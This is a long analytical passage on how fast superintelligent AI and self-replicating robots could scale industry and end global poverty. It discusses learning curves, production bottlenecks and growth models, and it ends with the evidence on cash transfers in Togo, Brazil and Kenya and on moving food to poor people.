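| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time (k) | Thousandfold increase | Millionfold increase | Upper limit |
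|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 20 years | none |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 9.4 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 5.9 years | 6 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2 years |

A thousandfold increase would turn today's five million industrial robots into five billion, more than the number of people now at work. With k = 3, the first three doublings would take three of the 5.4 years and bring the total to only 40 million. Because these early doublings take up most of the time, even a very large speed-up later would save little of it.

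Forethought expects k to lie between 1 and 5, based on other industries because it finds no trustworthy data for robots. Halving costs has taken 1 to 2.5 doublings in computer hardware, 2 to 10 in energy, 1 to 10 in chemicals and about 3 in the economy as a whole. The price of solar panels fell by 20% with each doubling. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, treats that rate as a reasonable middle value for robots, which corresponds to k = 3.1. But Todd also gives a range of 5% to 40% for other industries. At 5%, halving the cost would take more than thirteen doublings, and a thousandfold increase would take the full ten years.

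These cost curves come from industries where each doubling of production usually took years. Researchers were improving the products during that time, so some of the savings may have come from their work and not from the extra production. If so, doubling robot production every few months would cut costs less per doubling. But a superintelligence might learn much more from each robot than human engineers do.

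Making a factory cheaper also doesn't necessarily make it faster to build. Designers can cut its cost by using less steel, for example, but the concrete takes just as long to set.

### The fastest that machines could copy themselves

Doubling times can't keep halving forever, so Forethought uses biology to estimate how short they could get. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could in principle become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about once a day. Rats can double in about six weeks. Some bacteria double faster than either, but Forethought excludes them because they have no brains and might be too simple to build complex machines. It concludes that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks.

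As a check, Forethought extends its learning curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough for 100 trillion humanoids. The doubling time would then be a few days with slow learning, a few hours with medium learning, and less than a second with fast learning. Nobody could build a factory in less than a second, so at least the fast curve must flatten long before that point. The robots would also use 10,000 terawatts, ten times Freitas's heat limit, though solar power would add less net heat than that.

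Some critics think the minimum doubling time estimated from animals is too long, because evolution didn't select animals for copying speed alone. Others think animals are a poor guide to industry. A fruit fly eats fruit, which already contains most of the molecules it needs, whereas a robot factory has to start by mining, purifying and melting ore. A fly also only has to make more flies, while an industry that can end poverty has to make pipes, medicines and tractors as well as copies of itself.

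In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman says that duckweed doubles in a couple of days on sunlight alone, so fast growth doesn't require ready-made food. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that larger and more complex organisms generally copy themselves more slowly. Shulman agrees but thinks much of this trend comes from the difficulty of finding food. He notes that farm chickens with unlimited feed grow larger in six weeks than wild adults. That argument works for chickens, but farmers have to grow their feed, and a robot industry's mines and chip plants would likewise have to keep up with the robots.

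Solar power provides a more direct test because, according to Shulman, the best panels in sunny places generate as much energy as it took to make them in about eight months. If making the robots and factories took as much energy as making the panels, a fully solar-powered industry would need about 16 months to double. Building new panel factories quickly would lengthen the doubling time. Shulman nevertheless thinks the energy supply could eventually double in a month, because the price of panels has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he expects roughly another tenfold improvement. An industry that started on the existing power grid could double several times before reaching this limit.

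NASA's proposed lunar factory would have taken one year to copy itself, which is close to the other estimates, but even that factory would have imported a small share of its parts from Earth, including computer chips.

### Converting factories that already exist

The quickest way to get the first billion robots would probably be to convert car factories. Todd calculates that the world makes 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 million tonnes. If robots weigh 80 kg and half the capacity is lost in the conversion, the factories could make more than 800 million robots a year. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year would take 17 years even if production doubled every year, though he guesses that a superintelligence could speed this up by a factor of 2 to 10.

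Shulman described the same conversion on the Dwarkesh Podcast and expected it to lead to doubling times of less than a year, and later of months. He recognised that recovering a factory's cost in one year instead of ten would multiply capital costs tenfold. But he expected larger scale, better designs and free mental work to cut costs by about the same factor, bringing a $50,000 robot down to $5,000. Each of these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so his doubling time could be too.

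Both men cite the Second World War, when American car makers switched to making aircraft and tanks. US factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled about once a year, in a country that gave the work the highest priority. The later planes were also larger, so output by weight grew even faster.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked briefly at wartime data and thought that aircraft production might have grown tenfold in the first year or two, then doubled yearly. In a reply to Todd in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, he guessed that a similar effort could raise robot production from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years. That requires tenfold growth every year, so the fastest wartime growth would have to continue for all five years. With a superintelligence in charge and governments waiving their rules, he guessed that the same increase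 would take about one year. He argues that some companies already work several times as fast as their rivals, and that a superintelligence should beat the best of them by at least as much. This is a fair reason to expect a speed-up, but we can't calculate the size of the speed-up from it.

### What robots could do in 2026

All these estimates assume robots that can do most of what a manual worker does, and such robots do not exist yet. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, but most repeat a few movements in a fixed place. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) gives a market value of $16.7 billion a year, which works out to roughly $30,000 per robot.

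Humanoid robots are more flexible, and their numbers are growing quickly. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, with over 50,000 expected for the year, about three times as many as in 2025, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A second research firm counted about 19,100 in the same period, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). If shipments kept tripling from 50,000 a year, they would pass a billion a year in about nine years. The second firm expects much slower growth, to half a million a year by 2030.

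Prices have already fallen well below the $100,000 in the payback calculation. AgiBot, the largest maker, had about $300 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and shipped 9,700 robots. That averages $31,000 a robot, including any income from services. Some of these robots have wheels instead of legs, and AgiBot's rival Unitree says they shouldn't count as humanoids, but wheels are good enough for most factory floors. Shulman thinks hands are scarcer than legs.

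At $31,000, a robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in less than seven weeks. Few of today's robots do nearly that much work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that 33.6% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 4,000 robots. WAM's source puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, but that category may include robots that greet shoppers or guide museum visitors. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage in December.

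Reliability is one reason. A stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, so many manufacturers want machines that work 99.99% of the time. With machines that work 99% of the time, a factory would lose about five hours a month. The robot maker Agility has reached 99.99% in some specific applications but not in general-purpose work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*.

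In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) ruled out mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose factory helpers in the near or medium term. Its members include makers of conventional robots, and its forecasts can be cautious. It predicted 575,000 robot installations for 2025, and there were over 600,000. A superintelligence could probably write far better control software, which many engineers consider the main obstacle. It could install that software on existing robots in a day, but there are only about five million industrial robots and fewer than 200,000 humanoids.

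### Mines, chips and new factories

Once the converted plants were at full capacity, further growth would require new ones. The table shows how long plants typically take to build today and what could increase production in the meantime.

| New capacity | Usual time to first output | Supply in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Large factory | 1 to 2 years | Converted car plants |
| Advanced chip plant | 2 to 4 years | Chips intended for phones, cars and data centres |
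| Mine | Often over 15 years from discovery, of which construction takes 2 to 5 | Existing mines, stockpiles and scrap |

Much of the time it takes to open a mine goes on exploration, studies, permits and finance. A superintelligence could do the studies in hours, and an eager government could issue the permits in a day. Digging the mine and building its roads and processing plant would still take time, though companies have built very ambitious factories in less than a year.

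The first billion robots would weigh 80 million tonnes, about 4% of the steel the world makes in a year, so the supply of ordinary metal would not delay them. Special materials are more of a problem. One commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs* points to rare-earth metals such as neodymium, which are used in compact motors and are already in demand for data centres. Todd mentions a claim that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium production, but this looks too high. At the 0.3 kilowatts he gives for Tesla's robot, an eight-hour battery would hold 2.4 kilowatt-hours, about 4% of what an electric car's battery holds. A billion of these batteries would use as much lithium as 40 million electric cars, roughly twice the number sold each year.

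Chips could be the tightest limit. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman compares the raw computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that cost about $30,000, to that of a human brain, and uses ten million a year as a round number for new supply. Giving every robot its own H100 would take a hundred times that annual supply. Controlling a body probably takes much less computing than a whole brain does, and robots could share chips over a network, but the AI that runs the rest of the economy would also need chips.

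Chip plants are also expensive relative to what they produce. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. Even if it spent nothing on wages or materials, it would need 17 months of revenue to pay for a second set of plants, not counting the time to build them. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

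Self-driving taxis are an example of how slowly a working machine can spread. According to one speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Waymo basically has the technology but will still need years to replace most human taxi drivers, because factories and regulatory approval take time.

Capacity could still grow fast later even if plants take a long time to build. If builders started seven new plants for every existing one, capacity would be eight times as large after two years, equivalent to doubling every eight months. But the new plants would produce nothing until they were finished, so for the first year or two nearly all growth would have to come from converted factories, existing mines and people working under AI direction.

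## What slows growth when some work cannot be sped up

People living on $28 a day depend on nurses, teachers, courts and bus drivers as well as on robots and factories, and a new mine or chip plant needs land, permits and electricity. If some of this work stays at its old pace, it can hold back everything that depends on it, however fast robots and factories are built.

Economists study the problem by treating an economy as a list of tasks. People do some and machines do the rest, and automation gradually shifts more tasks to machines. Whether growth explodes depends mostly on what happens to the last few tasks that people still do.

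### When machines do everything

An economy can build more machines but not more workers. If a factory owner doubles the machines without hiring anyone, many of them stand idle, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. This is why countries can't grow ever faster just by adding equipment.

Machines that do all the work remove that limit. Output then rises in proportion to the stock of machines. In the simplest model that Aghion, Jones and Jones describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economy grows at the rate

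growth = i × A − d

where i is the share of output that goes into new machines, A is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. If i is 20%, A is 0.4 and d is 5%, the economy grows by 3% a year, which is nothing unusual. Replacing every worker is therefore not enough for an explosion. But if better technology doubles A, growth rises to 11%, and another doubling brings it to 27%.

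If machines also do the research that raises A, faster growth funds more research, which speeds up growth further. In the equations, output can then become infinite on a specific date, though this could not happen in a real economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. At that pace, output doubles in 2.6 years and rises fivefold in about six. They find that most standard growth models predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers at all or nearly all tasks.

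Growth could still accelerate even though new ideas are getting harder to find. In one calculation, based on a published estimate of how quickly American research runs into diminishing returns, this happens if doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by at least 60%. Economists usually expect output to rise by about 100%, because a second identical set of factories should produce as much as the first.

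They also show that explosive growth doesn't require better technology if AI workers are cheap enough. At 2023 prices, they estimate, hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then add AI workers and other capital fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, which some estimates allow, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. The $15,000 also excludes the cost of a robot's body.

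### Why a slow task can stop the explosion

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheap, so people spend a larger share of their money on whatever is still expensive. Growth then depends more and more on industries that improve slowly, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease.

Aghion and colleagues note that computers calculate about a hundred billion times as fast as they did during the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up. Power stations have improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. An economy needs both computing and electricity, so no amount of computing can make up for a shortage of electricity.

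Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks that cannot be sped up "weak links". If every task is necessary, total output stays finite even if output is infinite at 95% of them. Their examples of work that might stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines never learn to do the last few tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at them, which the paper assumes is 0.5% a year.

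In a middle case, which looks a lot like the past two centuries, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The economy can then grow at a steady rate indefinitely, because workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks.

Work that cannot be sped up could limit growth even with superintelligence. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that becomes infinitely good at mental work. Output stays finite unless the AI also finds ways to keep improving physical work, and there may be a physical limit to how much some of that work can improve.

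### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a job takes 100 hours of work, and nobody can speed up 5 of them. If AI makes the other 95 hours go ten times as fast, the whole job takes 14.5 hours, so the same workforce can do 6.9 times as many jobs. In general,

gain = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/g)

where s is the share of work that stays slow and g is the speed-up of the rest. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. As g grows without limit, the gain approaches 1/s.

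| Share of work that stays slow | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Most it can ever gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Bringing everyone to $28 a day takes roughly a fivefold rise in income on average. If 5% of work cannot be sped up, the economy can achieve that rise by doing everything else a little over six times as fast, which is far less than many forecasts of superintelligence assume. If the share is 20%, the economy could only just achieve it with infinitely fast machines, and at 30% even those would not be enough.

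A 3.3-fold gain would still be enormous for poor people if everyone's income rose in proportion. Someone on $3.00 a day would have about $10, well above the World Bank's $8.30 line, and someone on $8.40 would have about $28. The world already produces enough to end extreme poverty without any gain. So a bottleneck can rule out explosive growth and still leave more than enough output to end most poverty.

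How quickly the gain arrives also matters. A twentyfold rise over ten years is growth of 35% a year, which counts as explosive under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition even though it must end. Spread over thirty years, the same rise is 10.5% a year. That would never meet the definition, but incomes would still be five times as high after 16 years.

### How far other work can fill in

The formula assumes that every product needs its tasks in fixed amounts, but real economies are more flexible. A restaurant short of waiters, for example, can set up a buffet. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0 the amounts are completely fixed, and at 1 or above no single task can cap output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks in the American economy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for a related quantity, how easily firms can swap equipment for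 labour.

The formula also assumes that people whose work AI takes over move to the slow tasks. Jones and Tonetti instead hold the amount of slow work constant, and find that infinitely fast machines in all other tasks raise output by a factor of (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)). Erdil and Besiroglu let all the freed workers and equipment move, which raises output by a factor of (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)). With σ at 0.3, the exponents are about 0.43 and 1.43, so the two assumptions lead to very different gains.

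| Share of work that stays slow | Freed workers do not move | Freed workers all move |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 5.6 |

A fivefold gain is possible in the middle column only if less than about 2% of work stays slow, while in the last column 32% could stay slow. The economy will probably start near the middle column and move towards the last one, because a programmer can't become a nurse in a week but many could retrain within a few years. This is a reason to expect slower growth in the first months after a breakthrough than the AI's abilities alone would suggest.

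Erdil and Besiroglu think a bottleneck could well prevent explosive growth if humans still do 25% of tasks and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is only about a third. Even then, by their formula, output would rise eightfold.

Speeding up office work alone would do much less. Jones and Tonetti estimate that mental labour accounts for about a third of American GDP. If AI did all of it infinitely fast and nothing else changed, output would rise by 18% with σ at 0.3, by 50% at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level at 0.75. None of these increases would bring output to five times its old level. The figures may be too low because they assume manual work becomes no more productive, whereas Forethought's estimate of a tenfold gain came largely from AI making manual workers and their firms better. But they suggest that a superintelligence confined to computers, with no robots and no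 influence over how people work, could not get everyone to $28 a day by raising output.

### What the models forecast

Published forecasts of extra growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Cunningham (2025) lists estimates from about a quarter of a percentage point, by economists at the OECD and the European Central Bank, to 30%, by the research group Epoch AI.

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth is among the lowest. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. After ten years, the economy would be less than 1% larger than it would be without AI by his estimate, and about 7% larger by theirs. Both estimates are for a decade of fairly ordinary AI, so they are poor evidence about a machine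 that can do nearly everything.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pace of automation across American business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. At the growth rates in this second simulation, income per person would reach five times its 2020 level in the early 2040s, though the actual economy is already behind that schedule.

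The fast case is more relevant to superintelligence, but even it assumes that automation spreads gradually from where it is now. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the largest gains. An AI that could do nearly every task at once would skip much of this delay. Bayesian Investor makes a similar objection in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because they think automation will come earlier than Jones allows. The simulations also depend on data that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT which tasks in each industry machines had taken over, and when, a step they call "heroic". Their paper is still a preliminary draft.

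Economists seem to expect little extra growth even from very capable AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they considered a scenario in which AI by 2030 matches highly competent chief executives, and robots can run factories and find their way around any home. They gave it a 14% chance. The median economist expected the American economy to grow 3.5% a year in that scenario, compared with 2.5% overall. At 3.5%, output takes 47 years to rise fivefold. RAND, a research organisation, found that AI that can fully replace people adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, compared with AI that only assists them. If that came on top of 2% growth, output would take about 28 years to rise fivefold.

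Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), is at the other end of the range. In the model, investment in chips and research lets AI do more tasks, the extra automation raises output, and part of that output funds more investment. The model includes bottlenecks between tasks and makes it costly to expand equipment quickly. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the large gains arrive over roughly a decade.

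The dates from GATE deserve little weight. The sceptical podcast Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out that the model's default settings give world growth of 23% in 2027. That growth depends on far more investment than anyone made in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the ideal spending on AI that year at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centres. GATE also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, and *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that it ignores regulatory, legal and social friction. Epoch AI notes that the model also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would raise growth.

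Most of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks machines can take over and how soon. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide to how seriously each side takes weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against high confidence in that figure. For a superintelligence that could do all physical work, Erdil and Besiroglu's models fit better than Acemoglu's. But no data can show whether growth models still work when the economy grows 30% a year.

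### The argument that AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because after a technology is invented, firms still have to find uses for it, reorganise their work and learn to trust it. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners had to rearrange whole buildings around them.

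Recent figures show that firms' gains from AI lag behind what it can do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If the rise in activity is a true 2.8-fold speed-up, the bottleneck formula implies that about 64% of the work behind a release was not sped up. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. But more code does not always mean more useful work, so the true speed-up may be smaller, which would also make the share of work that was not sped up lower.

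McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. According to the US Census Bureau, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, AI would take another 13 years to reach every firm, though adoption often speeds up partway through.

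These figures describe AI that people use inside firms that people run, so we can infer little from them about a superintelligence that runs the firms itself. It could do the testing, planning and management that now hold back software releases, so the slow share of the work would shrink. It could also start new companies designed around AI, with no old buildings to rearrange or reluctant managers to persuade. If these companies had far lower costs, they might take business from existing firms that didn't change.

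An AI that runs a firm does not control the firm's customers, though. The extra software releases in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study brought no matching rise in downloads. An AI-run company would still need suppliers, land and licences, and many of the people it dealt with would take as long as usual to decide.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the better arguments against explosive growth, especially if robots prove much harder to develop than software. A ten-thousandfold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of only about 12% a year. But they think full automation could plausibly take about 30 to 40 years at most. They also argue that the gains would come unevenly. Each task that machines take over removes a bottleneck, and removing the last ones raises output the most, so growth could be modest for decades and then become very fast.

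### Land, energy, permits and law

Even an economy with no human workers would need space and power. Erdil and Besiroglu count about 1.5 million square kilometres of built-up land out of roughly 100 million that are habitable, though much of the rest is farmland or forest. Sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. The heat released by using energy is a tighter limit, which Freitas puts at 1,000 terawatts, about 50 times present energy use. With no gains in energy efficiency, an economy growing at 30% a year would expand fivefold in about six years and reach that limit in 15.

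Land and energy are therefore unlikely to keep the whole world poor, but they could still slow growth in some places. A city can't create more land beside its port, and a power line from a sunny region still takes time to build.

The pace of construction is a more immediate concern. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China's economy grew by about 10% a year for a long period and by around 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that best rate, but ending poverty would not. If the world only matched China's 10%, output would rise fivefold in 17 years, so it would produce enough to end poverty within a generation.

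Permits show how the bottleneck formula works on a single project. Suppose a power station takes two years to approve and two years to build. If robots build it ten times as fast, the project still takes 2.2 years, so the whole process is less than twice as fast. Better engineering cannot shorten the approval, but a government can if it chooses to, which makes legal delays the least predictable of the bottlenecks.

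Laws can also directly set the share of work that cannot be sped up. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a rule that bars AI from courtrooms or hospitals unless people supervise it. If such rules reserved 5% of all necessary work for people, the gain under the basic formula would be at most 20-fold, however capable the AI became.

They nevertheless doubt that regulation would prevent explosive growth, because governments that held back would give up enormous wealth and military strength. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took the machines and blueprints abroad anyway. This shows that it is hard to stop a useful technology from crossing borders, but it is weaker evidence about permits, because a steelworks is too large to build in secret.

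Some legal delays come from fixed schedules more than from opposition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed and many institutions would keep to their schedules. For decision-makers, a tenfold acceleration would be like living through history at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A parliament that passes one budget a year would pass one for every decade's worth of change. AI advisers could prepare better options, but legislators would still have to read them, bargain and vote.

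### Bottlenecks in a poor household's budget

Total output can be a misleading guide to poor people's living standards. Coey (2025) argues in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that living standards can rise greatly even when overall growth is slow. When an industry becomes very productive, its products get cheap and make up less of total spending, so further improvements add little to the growth rate. He thinks it is more useful to ask how productive each industry would become.

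For a poor family, the important industry is food. The bottleneck formula also applies to a household that has a fixed income and buys things in fixed proportions, with s as the share of its budget spent on things whose prices do not fall. Suppose everything except food becomes ten times cheaper. A family that spends half its money on food can afford 1.8 times as much as before, while one that spends a tenth on food can afford 5.3 times as much. If the price of food also halved, the poorer family could afford 3.3 times as much.

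## Getting money, food and services to poor people

If the world produces enough for everyone, the time it takes to reach poor people depends on what is being delivered. The table gives rough times for a country at peace with working roads and phone networks, once someone has agreed to pay.

| What people need | Time to reach most of them | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Days to weeks by phone, or months for people without phones or accounts | Registration |
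| Food, medicine and manufactured goods | Weeks to months | Ships, ports, trucks and storage |
| Water, power, housing and clinics | Years | Construction, land rights and staff training |
| Schooling | About a decade | The pace at which children learn |
| Safety from violence | Unpredictable | Decisions by governments and armed groups |

### Sending money by phone

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, confirmed its first Covid-19 cases in early March 2020. On 8 April its government launched a cash programme called Novissi. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. People dialled in from any mobile phone and entered their voter ID. If the voter roll listed them as informal workers in or around the capital, Lomé, the government sent them mobile money, which people can hold and spend through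 a basic phone. Each month for three months, women got $22.50 and men $20, in two instalments.

The government counted 4.4 million registration attempts on the first day and eventually paid about 510,000 people in this phase. It could move quickly because it had updated its voter roll a few months earlier and both of the country's phone companies already handled mobile money. The payments were only about 70 cents a day, often shared with a family, so they did not lift many people out of poverty.

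Brazil's president signed an emergency cash transfer into law on 2 April 2020, and the first monthly payments of 600 reais (about $115) went out a week later. The programme reached around 68 million people, nearly a third of the population. The share of Brazilians in extreme poverty, living on less than $2.15 a day, fell from about 5% in 2019 to about 2% in 2020, then rose to nearly 6% in 2021 after the government cut the payments. Cash transfers can therefore end most of a country's extreme poverty within months, but only while the payments continue.

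Aiken and colleagues cite estimates that governments and aid organisations worldwide started more than 3,300 new assistance programmes during the pandemic and paid over $800 billion in cash to more than 1.5 billion people. That is almost twice as many people as now live in extreme poverty, although many of the recipients were never that poor. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that nearly ending extreme poverty would cost roughly 0.3% of world GDP a year, and the pandemic programmes paid out about two and a half times that amount. So the world has already distributed cash on the scale needed, within about two years and without a superintelligence.

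### The people a phone programme misses

Later in 2020, Togo extended Novissi to the countryside with GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. The charity provided $4 million, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*. This was enough to pay 29% of the people in the country's 100 poorest cantons (its smallest administrative districts), but officials had no records showing who was poorest.

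Aiken and colleagues helped to choose the recipients. They picked the poorest cantons using wealth estimates another team had made from satellite images. Then they surveyed thousands of phone subscribers and trained an algorithm to find patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The algorithm estimated the consumption of every subscriber in those cantons, and the programme paid the people with the lowest estimates.

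The algorithm missed 53% of the poorest 29%. Picking people at random would have missed about 70%, and paying everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger districts, would have missed 61%. Phone data therefore helped, but only modestly. In a simulated national programme, the algorithm missed half of the poorest people, while a complete and up-to-date register of household characteristics would have missed 37%. When the model or phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 10–14%, so both need to be kept up to date.

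Many poor people dropped out before the algorithm could consider them:

- Only half of rural adults owned a phone in 2018–19, and only a third of rural women did. Sharing helped, because 77% of rural households had at least one phone and several people could register through it with their own SIM cards.
- Between 2% and 17% of adults had no voter ID.
- About 35% to 40% of eligible people tried to register.
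- Of the people who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average.
- The researchers could not match 27% of registrations to past phone records, so those people had no poverty score.

If the last three losses and the algorithm's errors were independent, the programme would have reached only about a tenth of the poorest voters in those cantons. The figure is rough because the losses overlap, but it shows that better poverty prediction alone would not have fixed the programme.

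World Bank surveys suggest that about 1.3 billion adults worldwide have no bank or mobile-money account and that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Poor people are more likely to be in these groups, though not everyone in them is extremely poor. Roughly 900 million of the adults without an account own a mobile phone, so a programme could probably open accounts for them fairly quickly. The rest would need a phone, a relative's help or cash delivered by hand.

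### When money is enough

Cash helps only if recipients can buy what they need. In a town where people usually buy 100 sacks of maize at $20 each, a transfer programme might give some of them a total of $400 more to spend on maize. If traders can bring in 20 more sacks, the price stays at $20 and people eat more. If the road is closed, the same 100 sacks sell for $24 each, and recipients get more maize while everyone else gets less.

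The best evidence on price effects comes from rural Kenya, where GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households between 2014 and 2017. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) divided 653 villages into groups of neighbours. Two-thirds of villages received transfers in some groups, chosen at random, and one-third did in the others. In villages that received transfers, every household with a thatched roof was eligible, and these made up about a third of households. During the peak year, the transfers equalled about 16% of those villages' total output.

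Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were consuming 13% more than they otherwise would have, mostly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

This multiplier comes from money changing hands several times. Egger and colleagues estimate that households spend about 76 cents of each extra dollar on things produced locally. The people who earn that money spend 76% of it locally too, and so on. If these rounds went on forever, they would add up to 0.76 / (1 − 0.76), or about $3.20, which is not far from the measured figure.

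The villages probably produced more without raising prices because local businesses had time to spare, though the study describes this explanation as speculative. The average shop or workshop had fewer than two customers an hour, and most had no employees. A mill owner who spends half the day waiting for grain can grind more without buying a second mill.

A co-founder of GiveDirectly co-wrote the study, but its randomised design and detailed price surveys make the result fairly convincing for this part of Kenya. It may not hold for whole countries. The programme came to less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, and traders could restock from the rest of the country by a main road. If the whole of Kenya received transfers worth 16% of its GDP, many of the extra goods would have to come through its ports. Money from abroad could pay for them, but it might also push up the exchange rate, which would hurt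 farmers and firms that export.

Nobody has tested transfers this large across an entire country. UDLAP's *Global Action Against Extreme Poverty* summarizes an August 2026 Brookings Institution plan for such a test, funded by about $1 billion a year in donations for five years. The summary also notes that cash cannot replace roads, schools or hospitals.

Even a well-run cash programme can take months to pay people in full. In GiveDirectly's programme in Kenya, the median household waited 47 days between registering and receiving a small first payment. Two large instalments came two and eight months after that, so the full sum took more than nine months to arrive. GiveDirectly chose that schedule, and its staff visited homes several times to check eligibility. A larger organisation could check eligibility and pay out the money faster.

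### Moving food and medicine

Where markets don't work, someone has to bring goods to poor people directly. Half a kilogram of grain a day provides about 1,800 calories, most of what a person needs. Giving that much to each of the 811 million extremely poor people would take about 400,000 tonnes a day, or eight large shiploads and more than 13,000 truckloads. A year's supply would be about 5% of the world's annual grain harvest. This is an upper limit, because most extremely poor people already eat something every day. The quantity is manageable, but a ship can take a month to cross an ocean, and the grain then has to travel inland, often on roads that flood in the rainy season. A superintelligence that had stored food nearby in advance could cut the delivery time to days.

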